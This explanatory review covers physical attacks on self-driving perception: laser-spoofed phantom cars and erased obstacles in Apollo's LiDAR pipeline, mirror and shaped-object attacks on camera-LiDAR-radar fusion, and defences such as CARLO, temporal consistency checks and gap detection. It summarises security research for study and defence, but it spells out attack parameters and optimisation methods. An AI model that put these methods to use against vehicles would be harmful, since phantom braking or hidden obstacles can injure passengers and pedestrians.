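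The method depends on the LiDAR firing its pulses at predictable times. Shin and colleagues found no automotive LiDAR whose specification mentioned randomised pulses, but the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that some newer models vary their timing.

### How Apollo turns points into obstacles

Apollo sorts the points on the road into a grid viewed from above, with cells about 23 centimetres wide. *3D Obstacle Perception*, part of Apollo's documentation, lists the eight values that the software computes for each cell: the number of points, their greatest height, their mean height, the brightness of the highest point, the mean brightness, the cell's direction, its distance, and whether it contains any points. The result is an array of 8 × 512 × 512 numbers, which a neural network can process in much the same way as a picture, but with eight colour channels instead of three.

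For each cell, the network estimates "objectness", the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and "positiveness", a confidence score for the detection. It also estimates the object's centre and height, and whether it is a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or something else.

Conventional code then ignores cells with an objectness below 0.5 and groups the others by their estimated centres, so that cells pointing to the same place form one candidate object. It removes a candidate if its average positiveness is below 0.1 or if it contains fewer than three points. These low thresholds make sense for a self-driving car, where overlooking a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm, but they also mean that the code will not reject a "car" just because it has far too few points for a real one.

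Apollo tracks the remaining candidates by matching them with objects from earlier scans, using features such as position, direction, size and number of points. Finally, it combines the LiDAR's objects with the radar's. An object stays on the combined list as long as at least one sensor still reports it, so under this rule a phantom in the LiDAR data does not need radar confirmation.

### Why replaying the pulses failed

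Cao and colleagues first reproduced the KAIST attack indoors. They raised the number of false points from ten to around 100 by using a laser that could fire more often and a lens to focus it. These points covered all 16 vertical angles and 8 degrees horizontally. Only about 60 appeared reliably, near the centre of the beam where the light was strongest. The researchers took 60 as the attacker's limit and also tested 20 and 40 to represent less capable equipment.

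That limit reflects their equipment. With a better lens and more accurate timing, Sun, Cao and colleagues reached 200 stable points across 10 degrees in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). *Navigating Threats* describes a later attack that injected thousands of points.

Cao and colleagues added false points to point clouds that the Apollo team had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the combined data. They first replayed the points from the KAIST experiments and from their own, then placed their own points at 100 different angles around the car. Finally, they generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each, at distances of 4 to 6 metres. None of these attempts made Apollo report an obstacle.

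One reason is size. At a distance of 5 metres, 8 degrees spans only

2 × 5 × tan 4° ≈ 0.7 metres

which is about three cells of Apollo's grid and less than half the width of a car. A real car just ahead spans about 15 degrees and returns around 2,000 points, by Sun and colleagues' count. Yulong Cao told Communications of the ACM's *Driverless Cars Face Laser Sabotage* that the network had learned what real obstacles look like, and that the laser could not imitate anything so dense.

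The position and shape of the points mattered as well as their number. The random patterns failed with 160 points, while some later attacks succeeded with only 20. The researchers therefore looked for arrangements that the network would wrongly classify as an obstacle.

### Searching for a convincing arrangement

Unlike the usual formula for an adversarial example, the one that Cao and colleagues used does not limit the size of the change. It only requires that the laser can produce it:

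min L(x ⊕ t′; M)  subject to  t′ = Φ(T′)  and  T′ ∈ A

Here T′ is a set of false points, and A contains every set that the laser can produce. Φ turns points into Apollo's grid of features, so t′ is the grid for the false points alone, while x is the grid for the real scene. M is the neural network, and the loss L should fall as the network comes closer to reporting an obstacle.

The symbol ⊕ stands for merging the two grids, which takes more than addition. The numbers of points in a cell do add up, but the greatest height is the larger of the two values, and the mean height is a weighted average:

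h = (n₁h₁ + n₂h₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ real points have a mean height of h₁, and n₂ false points have a mean height of h₂.

The researchers designed the loss around the two scores that decide whether Apollo keeps a candidate:

L = Σ G (1 − P · O)

The sum runs over all cells. O is a cell's objectness and P its positiveness, so a cell contributes less as the two scores rise. The weight G is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle and decreases with distance from that spot. The loss does not have to come near zero, because a cell that just meets both thresholds, with an objectness of 0.5 and a positiveness of 0.1, still contributes 95% of its maximum.

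The attacker could in principle choose the position of every point. Cao and colleagues instead started from false points they had recorded in the laboratory and moved them all together, using just three parameters:

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

z′ = s z

In these equations, x, y and z are the coordinates of a point. The angle θ rotates the group of points around the LiDAR, τ moves it nearer or further away, and s stretches or compresses its height. These parameters correspond to what the attacker can do by changing the timing of the pulses or the position of the laser. The match is not exact because the equations allow any height, whereas the VLP-16 measures only at vertical angles 2 degrees apart, which puts neighbouring lines about 17 centimetres apart at 5 metres. In the 2020 paper, Sun and colleagues moved each false point to the nearest direction in which the LiDAR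 fires.

At each step, an optimiser improves the parameters by calculating how a slight movement would change the loss. Apollo's grid makes this difficult because a point that moves by a centimetre usually stays in the same cell. Most of the features then stay the same until the point crosses into the next cell, when they change suddenly. To avoid these jumps, the researchers moved the grid of features instead of the points and calculated each new value as a weighted average of four neighbouring cells, which changes gradually.

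Even so, the optimiser often got stuck. When the researchers plotted the loss against the angle and the distance, the surface was almost flat overall but covered in small bumps. With small steps, the optimiser settled in the nearest dip, which was rarely deep enough. With large steps, the bumps sent it in the wrong direction.

They solved this by running the optimiser from n² starting points, one for each combination of n evenly spaced angles and n distances. The broad search finds promising regions, and the optimiser then makes small improvements. This is practical because there are so few parameters. Twenty values for each of two parameters make 400 starting points, whereas an attacker who could change every pixel of an image could never cover all the possibilities this way.

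### How often the attack worked

The researchers tested the method on 300 point clouds from the Sunnyvale recording. They counted an attack as successful if Apollo reported an obstacle between 2 and 8 metres in front of the car. With 60 false points, the success rate was around 75%.

The success rate with several starting points averaged 43.3% across 20, 40 and 60 points, compared with 18.9% when the optimiser had only one. If that average weights each point count equally, the rate with 20 and 40 points averaged only about 27%. The paper calls the gain from the extra starting points 2.65-fold, but 43.3 divided by 18.9 is about 2.3. Its introduction reports an improvement from 30% to around 75%, which appears to refer to 60 points only.

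All the successful phantoms came out as vehicles, although nothing in the loss asked for a particular type of object.

The 300 point clouds came from one 30-second drive. The LiDAR made about ten scans a second, so the researchers used practically every scan, and neighbouring scans show almost the same scene. The 75% figure is therefore a good estimate for that stretch of road, but other streets could give quite different results.

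An attacker could not prepare a new set of points for every scan, so Cao and colleagues also tested whether one set would keep working as the car moved. They took the sets that had succeeded and added each one to the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds. With 60 points, the average success rate stayed above 75%. Since only about three-quarters of the sets had succeeded initially, the chance that any one set works on a given later scan is closer to 56%.

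A second test checked whether the attack would work with imprecise equipment. A laser never produces exactly the same points twice, so the researchers recorded five more sets in the laboratory and moved them using the parameters calculated for the original. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with 20 points, 82% with 40 and 90% with 60, so an attacker does not need to reproduce a calculated arrangement exactly. However, the variation came from indoor equipment aimed at a stationary LiDAR, and a moving target would probably cause more.

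### Help from the road surface

The researchers examined one phantom made with 20 false points and found that the obstacle Apollo detected contained 283 points. The other 263 were real reflections from the road.

The extra points appeared because Apollo flattens the scene into a grid. Suppose a cell contains nine points from the road, at a height of zero, and the attacker adds one at 1.5 metres. The cell's maximum height is now 1.5 metres, its mean height is 15 centimetres and it contains ten points. These values do not show that nine of the ten points are on the ground. If the network classifies the cell as part of a vehicle, Apollo includes the points in it, including those from the road, in that vehicle.

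A few points in the right cells can therefore be enough to make the network treat the surrounding road as part of an obstacle, so the attacker does not have to fake a whole car. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground reflections before the network processes the data, and either keeping more information about height or not flattening the point cloud at all. They did not build or test these defences in the 2019 study.

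### Braking and freezing in a simulator

The researchers then tested whether a phantom would change how the car drives. They used Sim-control, a simulator that comes with Apollo and replays recorded sensor data. The project's website, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, lists the software version as Apollo 3.0.

In the first scenario, a phantom appeared just ahead of a moving car. Apollo stopped the car, cutting its speed from 43 km/h to zero within one second. This deceleration, about 1.2 g, is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Sim-control allowed it because the program does not simulate vehicle physics and simply moves the car as Apollo has planned. The experiment shows that Apollo would order an emergency stop. A real car would take longer to stop, but the braking could still injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

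In the second scenario, the phantom appeared while the car was waiting at a red light, and the car stayed where it was when the light turned green. A stationary car is an easier target because the attacker can keep the laser aimed at the same place. Blocking a single car can also hold up a whole junction.

Apollo can overtake an obstacle or steer around it, but both manoeuvres need room. By default, it needs at least 15 metres to pass a stationary object. The phantoms were much closer, so it could only stop. This is why the researchers had aimed to create an obstacle right in front of the car rather than further down the road.

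For both scenarios, the researchers fed the simulator a continuous series of point clouds in which the attack had already succeeded. The results therefore show what Apollo does when the phantom is present throughout, but not how often it would brake if the phantom kept disappearing, as it would in a real attack that worked on only some scans.

### From the laboratory to a real car

The experiments did not use a real car. Cao and colleagues aimed the laser at a 16-beam VLP-16 in a room, but the recording from Sunnyvale came from a 64-beam Velodyne HDL-64E. They argued that an attack on one sensor should also work on the other because their designs are similar. That is plausible, but they did not test the laser on the HDL-64E.

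Adding points to a recording also differs slightly from attacking a sensor. In two of its three modes, the VLP-16 reports only one point in each direction, so a false point would replace a real one. This probably makes little difference when only 60 of the many thousands of points in a scan are false.

The attack required white-box access, which was easy to get for Apollo because its code is public, but few companies publish their software. Sun and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, later tested whether the attack would work on other detectors. They took 20 sets of points that fooled Apollo 5.0 and tried them on PointPillars and PointRCNN. None worked on either. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the search for each type of network or find a weakness that many networks share, as Sun and colleagues later did.

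Results differed even between versions of Apollo. Sun and colleagues found that false points placed without optimisation, which had always failed in 2019, were much more successful against Apollo 5.0. They name Apollo 2.5 as the target of the original attack, although the driving simulations used version 3.0. Apollo has since replaced the network. Apollo's *Lidar Perception*, which describes a later version, names PointPillars as the main detection method.

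It is also unclear whether the 2019 network ever controlled a car on public roads. Cao and colleagues noted that Apollo had more than 100 partners and mass-production agreements with companies including Volvo and Ford. But Apollo's documentation describes the network it supplied as a sample for experiments only, and a partner may have used a different one.

With a moving car, the attacker would also have to keep the laser aimed at a small sensor, either from the roadside or from another vehicle. The device doesn't have to be directly ahead of the car, though, because the phantom appears close to the LiDAR. Suppose the device stands 3.5 metres to the side of the car's path. When the car is 20 metres away, the device is about 10 degrees off the line of travel. A phantom in that direction, 5 metres from the LiDAR, is less than a metre off centre and so still blocks the car. As the car gets closer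 to the device, the angle grows quickly and the phantom moves out of the car's path.

Cao and colleagues wrote that they could not prove the attack was feasible on a real car without road tests. According to Communications of the ACM, they planned to test vehicles on an outdoor track next.

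## How did LiDAR attacks develop after 2019, and which defences were built?

The 2019 attack needed only 60 false points to make Apollo report a vehicle, although a real car directly ahead returns about 2,000. In 2020, Sun and colleagues at Michigan and Irvine studied why so few points were enough and found a weakness that Apollo shared with other detectors. An attacker could exploit it without access to the software.

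### Why a few points can pass for a car

A real car returns few points if another car blocks most of the LiDAR's view of it, or if it is far away, where the laser beams are widely spaced. Detectors have to recognise such cars. But an unobstructed car 6 metres ahead would return far more than 40 points.

Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell a real nearby car from the points of a partly hidden or distant car moved close to the sensor. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away from the KITTI road recordings, which were made with a 64-beam LiDAR. They then moved each car's points to between 5 and 8 metres in front of the recording car, with nothing blocking the view.

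The researchers ran three detectors on the altered scenes: Apollo 5.0, PointPillars, which divides the scene into vertical columns, and PointRCNN, which works on individual points. All three reported every car that they had moved. The confidence scores changed by less than 10% for almost all the hidden cars and by less than 7.5% for almost all the distant ones. One set of 38 points fooled all three detectors.

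The researchers say this happens because the networks respond mainly to local patterns. A partly hidden car may be many metres behind the car that hides it, so the network learns to recognise the visible part without checking whether something is blocking the rest. Designers also make detectors insensitive to an object's position so that they can recognise a car at any distance.

### Replaying a hidden car

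An attacker can copy the points of a hidden or distant car and replay them at close range. The attacker needs to know how the LiDAR fires, but doesn't need to know anything about the neural network.

Sun and colleagues collected 100 sets of up to 200 points, the limit of their laser, from hidden cars in KITTI. They generated another 100 sets by simulating a LiDAR aimed at a digital model of a car. They added these sets to about 15,000 KITTI point clouds, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car carrying the LiDAR. An attack succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle there with a confidence above its default threshold. The average success rate was around 80%. With more than 60 points, it exceeded 80% on all three detectors, and above 80 points it levelled off at about 85%.

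These large tests were simulations. For a physical test, the researchers programmed two of the generated patterns, with 140 and 47 points, into their laser equipment and fired them at a VLP-16 in the laboratory. They added the resulting points to KITTI scenes and fooled Apollo in 87.7% of cases, PointPillars in 98.1% and PointRCNN in 74.9%. Two patterns are a small sample, and the equipment could place points only to within about 10 centimetres. In simulation, errors of about that size lowered the success rate to around 70%. According to the project's website, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, road tests were too expensive.

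A common defence against adversarial examples is to include them in the training data. The researchers tried this by adding two fake cars to each training scene. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, while accuracy on the real cars that were hardest to see dropped by more than 10%. These poor results are unsurprising, since the fake points look just like those of a real hidden car unless the network also considers what is in front of them.

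### CARLO and the light that passes through a fake car

CARLO, the first of two defences by Sun and colleagues, uses the fact that every LiDAR point also shows that the straight path from the sensor to that point was clear. A solid car blocks light, so the LiDAR can't see most of the space inside the box that a detector draws around it. A fake car made of 60 points has large gaps, so the LiDAR still measures the road and buildings behind it.

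CARLO's more thorough check divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and traces the laser beams through them. It then calculates

f = cells that light passed through / all cells in the box

In the data that the researchers used to set the thresholds, f was always higher for fake cars than for real ones. But the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a complete LiDAR scan. A faster check counts points:

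g = points behind the box / all points in line with the box

This takes about 5 milliseconds, but reflections from the ground make it less reliable. CARLO therefore calculates g first to classify the clear cases, and traces beams only for the uncertain ones. It takes 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average.

CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%, and the rate stayed below 9.5% even with 200 spoofed points. It also reduced the success rate of the 2019 attack on Apollo 5.0 from more than 95% to less than 5%. The few real cars that CARLO wrongly rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

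### Building the sensor's viewpoint into the detector

Seen from the LiDAR, a hidden car is right next to the car that hides it, even if they are many metres apart on the road. The second defence, sequential view fusion, uses this view. It converts each point's coordinates (x, y, z) into a column c and a row r of a picture:

c = arctan(y / x) / Δθ

r = arctan(z / √(x² + y²)) / Δφ

The angles Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical spacing of the laser beams, and the results are rounded down to whole numbers. A real car nearby forms a solid patch in this picture, while the points of a fake car are scattered among background points.

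Some detectors already combined this front view with a three-dimensional one. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them and found that they were as easy to fool as PointPillars alone, because the networks relied mainly on the three-dimensional view. Sequential view fusion makes the detector rely more on the front view. One network uses only the front view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. An ordinary detector then processes the points together with these scores.

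The average success rate fell to 2.3%, and it stayed below 4.5% with 200 points. However, the detector needs retraining and becomes slightly less accurate. The table gives average precision for car detection, a standard score out of 100 that reflects missed cars and false alarms. KITTI grades each car by how much of it is visible.

| Detector and difficulty | Original | With CARLO | With sequential view fusion |
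|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, moderate | 76.9 | 78.6 | 74.1 |
| PointPillars, hard | 72.1 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| PointRCNN, moderate | 78.6 | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| PointRCNN, hard | 77.6 | 77.6 | 74.8 |

CARLO slightly improved PointPillars because it also removed some ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed that the detector had taken for a vehicle.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew about the defences. They tried to evade CARLO by using an optimiser to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. They also used an optimiser to try to raise the front-view scores in sequential view fusion. Neither attack worked, but the optimiser could only rotate the whole group of points or move it nearer or further away, so an attacker who could rearrange individual points might do better.

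Sun and colleagues conceded that neither defence is guaranteed to work. They argued that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points in the pattern a real car would return, no model-level check could tell the difference, and the car should brake. On their website, they called such a large injection impractical in the near future, but later attacks injected more. *ATLAS* (2026), by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, cites a 2023 laser attack that injected up to 4,200 points in any chosen shape and a 2025 attack that used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000.

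### Later tests of the defences

Even an attacker limited to 200 points can get around CARLO. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), from Duke and Michigan, rebuilt both defences for *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* and confirmed that they worked against fake cars just ahead. But at 30 metres, the attack succeeded nearly as often with CARLO as without it. Fewer beams cross a distant bounding box, so a sparse fake looks more like a real car. An attacker could start a phantom at 40 metres and move it towards the victim's car, which might brake before the phantom came close enough for CARLO to reject it.

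They also made CARLO reject real cars, which can be more dangerous than the attack CARLO stops. False points behind a real car make it seem as if light had passed through it, so CARLO treats the car as a fake. With up to 200 randomly scattered points, this worked on about 40% of cars at 50 metres.

Another approach compares successive scans, because a real car does not suddenly appear. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) introduced this idea for point clouds in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. Their method, 3D-TC2, predicts how objects will move and compares the prediction with the detector's bounding boxes. *ADoPT*, by Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) at Michigan and Nvidia, uses the points directly, so that errors in the boxes would not affect the result.

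ADoPT estimates how each point in the last ten scans is moving and shifts it to where it should be in the newest scan. It then merges the old and new points, groups them into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. Any remaining cluster has no match in the earlier scans and may be fake.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on nuScenes, a set of recordings made with a 32-beam LiDAR. CARLO wrongly flagged 47% of the clean scans and detected only 48% to 54% of the attacks, which is little better than guessing. Cho and colleagues attribute this to bounding boxes that fit the objects badly. It may also be because CARLO was developed on recordings from a 64-beam LiDAR. When 3D-TC2 used PointPillars, it detected 98.6% of fake cars made with many points but only 56.9% of fake pedestrians. ADoPT detected 97.2% of those cars and 95.2% of the pedestrians, and wrongly flagged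 4.5% of clean scans. It detected 85.4% of fake cars made with few points, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%.

These results are good for a comparison of methods, but not yet good enough for use in a car. At ten scans a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to produce a result, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A faster setting took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the accuracy. The researchers also used different clustering settings for attacks with many points and attacks with few, although nobody would know in advance which kind a real car would face. They tested only phantoms that appeared in a single scan. A phantom that lasted longer could build up a history across scans, unless the software deleted its points at once, as the researchers propose.

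### Making a real obstacle disappear

All these defences look for objects that should not be there. *You Can't See Me* (2022), by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, describes an attack that instead erases real obstacles from the point cloud. The team came from Michigan, the University of Florida and the University of Electro-Communications, and presented the work at USENIX Security in 2023. The University of Florida (2022) announced the attack as the first to trick a self-driving car's LiDAR into deleting data about obstacles. Earlier attacks had hidden objects by confusing the neural network, for instance with extra points around them.

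The new attack exploits two ordinary features of LiDAR systems. By default, the sensor keeps only the strongest echo from each direction. The sensor and the driving software also discard points that seem very close, because these often come from rain or the car's own roof. The VLP-16 discards anything nearer than 40 centimetres, and Apollo's default settings for that sensor raise the limit to 90 centimetres.

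The attacker sends a strong pulse that reaches the LiDAR within about 6 nanoseconds of the sensor firing its own, as if reflected from an object less than 90 centimetres away. The sensor keeps this pulse instead of the weaker echo from a real object, such as a pedestrian. A filter then discards the false point as too close, which leaves no point in that direction. The attacker does not need access to the neural network or precise placement of the points. The attack also worked when the VLP-16 was set to record two echoes, because the false pulse was so strong that the sensor registered no other.

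Cao and colleagues reliably erased all points within a horizontal angle of 45 degrees, about 3,600 in total, when the laser was indoors and 2.5 metres from a VLP-16. Outdoors, the attack worked from up to 10 metres but removed fewer points as the distance grew, and fewer by day than by night. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked by, 4 metres in front of a stationary LiDAR, while the laser stood 8 metres away. All of the pedestrian's points disappeared, and the open-source driving system Autoware detected nothing there.

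The researchers removed points from KITTI recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles to find out how much an attacker must erase. On average, Apollo 5.0 stopped detecting a pedestrian when the gap was 3 degrees wide and a vehicle when it was 15 degrees wide. The corresponding widths were 2 and 6 degrees for PointPillars and 8 and 23 degrees for Autoware, but the researchers counted an attack on Autoware as successful only when every point was gone. They also tested three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. These detected between 63% and 80% of pedestrians before the attack, and a 4-degree gap reduced that share to 4% in all three.

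They then simulated the effect on driving with Apollo 5.0, assuming the attack erased every point in its range. The car sped up towards 32 km/h instead of braking and hit the obstacle, even when the obstacle was in the erased area for only 40% of the journey.

The physical test with a moving car was much less demanding. The researchers mounted a VLP-16 on a car and drove it at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres away, while a camera-guided mount kept the laser aimed at the sensor. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a 92.7% success rate, and all of them with an 83.6% success rate. The drive takes less than four seconds, so these percentages may come from only a few dozen scans. The test shows that the laser can follow a slow car at close range.

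### Detecting a missing obstacle

CARLO made the removal attack slightly easier, reducing the average gap needed to hide a pedestrian from 3.3 to 2.7 degrees. When the laser had erased most of a real pedestrian, PointPillars sometimes still detected the rest, but CARLO rejected the few remaining points as fake.

Cao and colleagues proposed two defences. One is fake shadow detection. A solid object casts a shadow, which is an area behind it from which the LiDAR gets no echoes, and the software raises an alarm if it finds a shadow with no object to explain it. This caught 91.2% of attacks on recorded scenes, but it also gave a false alarm in 17.5% of clean ones, and the calculation is slow.

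The other defence is simpler and worked better. It sorts the points by horizontal direction and raises an alarm if it finds a gap wider than 1 degree, because a normal scan has points all the way round. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 scans from real attacks on the VLP-16. It correctly raised no alarm on 99.98% of about 7,480 clean KITTI scenes, and it took about 8 milliseconds per scene.

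An alarm indicates that LiDAR data is missing in one direction, but it does not restore the missing pedestrian to the data. The check also cannot detect added objects. In principle, an attacker who could place a few false points in the gap might evade the check, since it only looks for directions with no points.

Other removal attacks may not leave a clean gap. *Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) used a different method, which also works on newer LiDARs and removed more than 72% of the points in an area 10 metres square. A related attack, high-frequency removal, fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so false echoes overwhelm the real ones and the points end up at random distances. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that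 software cannot recover the scene from such a point cloud. It proposes using a neural network to reconstruct the true distances from the full waveform, the record of received light that the LiDAR picks its echoes from.

### Better detectors and attacks without a laser

Zhang and colleagues tested whether advances in object detection have made cars safer from these attacks. They simulated attacks that add false objects and attacks that remove real ones, using Waymo's public driving recordings and nine detectors, some of which combine up to 32 scans. The more accurate detectors tended to resist removal better but were easier to fool with added objects. When 500 to 1,000 false points imitated a parked car, the attack's success rate ranged from 32% against CenterPoint, the least accurate detector on clean data, to 54% against one of the most accurate. When the simulated laser erased points within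 a 60-degree sector, CenterPoint missed the target in 77% of cases and the most accurate detector missed it in 50%. With a 20-degree sector, where a real laser erases nearly every point, all nine detectors missed the target at least 94% of the time.

The success rates for added objects are lower than the 80% reported in 2020, but Zhang and colleagues placed their phantom objects further away and counted a success only if the detector's bounding box closely overlapped the intended one. The lower rates therefore do not mean that newer detectors are safer. The 2020 study had already found that PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as training made them more accurate.

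Both results may have the same cause. To give a detector more examples, developers often copy cars from one training scene and paste them into another, without checking whether a LiDAR could have detected them there. A detector trained this way learns to classify pasted cars as real, and an injected car looks much the same. The evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied. The success rate of removal attacks fell slightly, from 86.8% to 82.3% with the widest sector, but added objects fooled the detector more often in five of six tests. They concluded that the weakness comes from training rather than a lack of memory. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

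Some recent attacks need no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how a mirror can both add objects to LiDAR data and remove them. The mirror deflects the LiDAR's pulses onto something else, and the sensor places that object behind the mirror because it calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line. Randomising the timing of the pulses would not help, because the echoes are genuine. *MirrorGuard* (November 2026) presents software that removes the phantom points.

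Attackers can also target the car's estimate of its own position, which many systems calculate by matching successive point clouds. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) disrupts this matching with moving false points. Its proposed defence uses an inertial sensor, which measures the car's motion independently of the LiDAR.

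## Does checking several sensors or vehicles against each other stop the attacks?

A false laser pulse can add a car to a LiDAR's point cloud but not to a camera's image, so software that compares the two can notice the difference. Many researchers therefore came to regard sensor fusion, which companies use mainly for accuracy, as a general defence. They argued that if at least one source is free of tampering, some rule for combining the sources can expose a false object or recover a hidden one. This assumes that an attacker cannot corrupt every source at once.

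It also shows only that a suitable rule exists. A real system has to use one without knowing which sensor an attacker will target. Suppose it accepts an object when at least k of its n sensors report it. The attacker then has to corrupt

k sensors to create a phantom

n − k + 1 sensors to hide a real object

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes phantoms harder to create makes real objects easier to hide. A car with a camera and a LiDAR will brake for a phantom in just one of them if it acts on a detection from either sensor, but if it requires both to detect an object, it will miss a pedestrian whom the attacker has erased from one. Real fusion software can also weigh confidence and distance, but it faces the same trade-off.

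### A false car in line with a real one

Hallyburton and colleagues measured how much fusion, which here means combining LiDAR with a camera, helps against LiDAR spoofing. They added false points to recorded road scenes and ran eight perception programs on them, five of which use fusion. When the false points imitated a car without regard to what the camera showed, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some of the fusion programs.

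They then placed the points in line with a real car. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a box around a car in the picture fits an object anywhere in a long, widening region of space called a frustum. This attack worked against all eight programs. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but nothing about the software. A random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car.

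Some fusion programs match each car in the picture to only one object in the point cloud. If they match the car to the false points, it seems to have moved, perhaps to a safe distance. The camera works correctly throughout this attack, so the assumption behind fusion holds. The defence still fails because an uncorrupted sensor helps only if it measures something that contradicts the false reading.

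### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested whether an attacker could defeat a camera and LiDAR at once. The four joint first authors worked at Michigan, Irvine, NVIDIA and Arizona State. The team altered an object's shape, because shape affects both where laser pulses reflect and how the object looks in a picture. Both sensors measure the altered object correctly, so this attack, like a sticker on a traffic sign, is not sensor spoofing.

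The researchers began with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface consists of small flat faces. An optimiser moved the corners of these faces to minimise

E[Lₐ(t(S′)) + λ Lᵣ(S′, S)]  subject to  Δ(S′, S) ≤ ε

S is the original object and S′ is the altered one. Lₐ adds up the two networks' confidence that an object is there, and Lᵣ, weighted by λ, penalises shapes that would be hard to print. Each t is a random rotation or shift, and E averages over them so that the shape works from different positions. Δ measures the change in shape. In the main tests, no corner could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

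As in 2019, the sudden jumps in Apollo's grid values got in the optimiser's way. This time the researchers replaced each jump with a steep curve:

s(r) = ½ − ½ tanh(μ(r − L/2))

Here r is the point's distance from the cell's centre along one axis, L is the cell's length and μ sets the steepness. The value is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside. Multiplying the values for the three axes estimates whether the point is in the cell, and adding these products for all points gives the number of points in it.

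An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their final lists of detected objects can recover it.

| Setting | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded road scenes, object added digitally | Camera and LiDAR | Both missed it in 91–100% of scenes |
| Real vehicle, printed 75 cm cube | LiDAR only | Missed it in 107 of 108 scans (99.1%) |
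| Miniature road, printed cone | Camera and LiDAR | Both missed it at 17 or 18 of 20 positions (85–90%) |
| Driving simulator, digital cone | Complete Apollo system | Collision in 100 of 100 runs |

The vehicle test used an older Apollo network, which also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 15 of 99 scans. The team lost access to the vehicle before it could run the camera experiments. According to the website for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, neither sensor ever detects the object in the videos from the vehicle, but the paper gives figures only for the LiDAR.

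The paper reports results from a real camera and a real LiDAR together only for the miniature test. The cone in that test stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, and a car at normal speed would have to detect it much earlier to stop in time. The evidence for longer distances is digital. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with the cone 5 to 35 metres away in recorded scenes. In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road and always stopped for an ordinary cone. The 100 collisions show that the attack is reliable in that scene, but they do not cover other traffic situations.

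The attacker also needed white-box access to the networks. The researchers tried a black-box method, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies the shape and keeps the most promising versions. It succeeded in 9% of scenes, barely more than the 8% for random dents of a similar size. More computing time might improve it.

An attacker could instead design the object for software that is available and use it against another system. Toy cars designed for one pair of networks fooled another pair about 75% of the time. However, the four pairs combined just two LiDAR networks and two camera networks, so two-thirds of the possible transfers were between pairs that shared a network. Both LiDAR networks also came from Apollo. The result is therefore weak evidence about other companies' software. The researchers notified 31 companies but could not test any of this software. They also did not test systems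 that use a neural network for fusion.

Defences that work on the networks were only partly effective. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the attack's success rate with the cone from 100% to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. An attacker who designed the shape with the smoothing in mind might do better.

### Attacks on radar as well

Cao, Wang and colleagues left out radar because fusion research at the time rarely used it. They found ten fusion designs for self-driving cars at leading conferences between 2017 and 2019, and all ten combined only cameras and LiDAR. Radar also measures distance, but less precisely. The omission matters because Apollo could combine LiDAR with radar. The researchers thought radar might make the attack harder but would not make it impossible, because an object's shape also affects radar echoes.

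In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked all three sensors. The team, from Buffalo and three other American universities, not Michigan, used small boards with a metal surface and a coloured pattern. The pattern misleads the camera's network, and the board itself changes the point cloud. The metal reflects radar waves like a mirror, and at the right angle it sends them away from the sensor. The board does not have to cover the whole car behind it, because the echo only has to fall below the threshold that radar software uses to ignore background noise.

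Two drones held two such boards, totalling about a quarter of a square metre, near a stationary car. The researchers drove a test vehicle towards the car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres away. Without the boards, each sensor detected the car in at least 97% of frames. With them, all three sensors missed the car in 90% of 351 frames. At 5 to 10 metres, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames, but a vehicle that close would often be unable to stop in time.

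When the researchers fed the detection results into Apollo's planning software, it drove into the car in both scenes they tested, but the test vehicle itself did not crash. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the perception software and could choose the location in advance. Within those limits, this is stronger physical evidence than the miniature cone provided, because it involved full-size vehicles and all three sensors.

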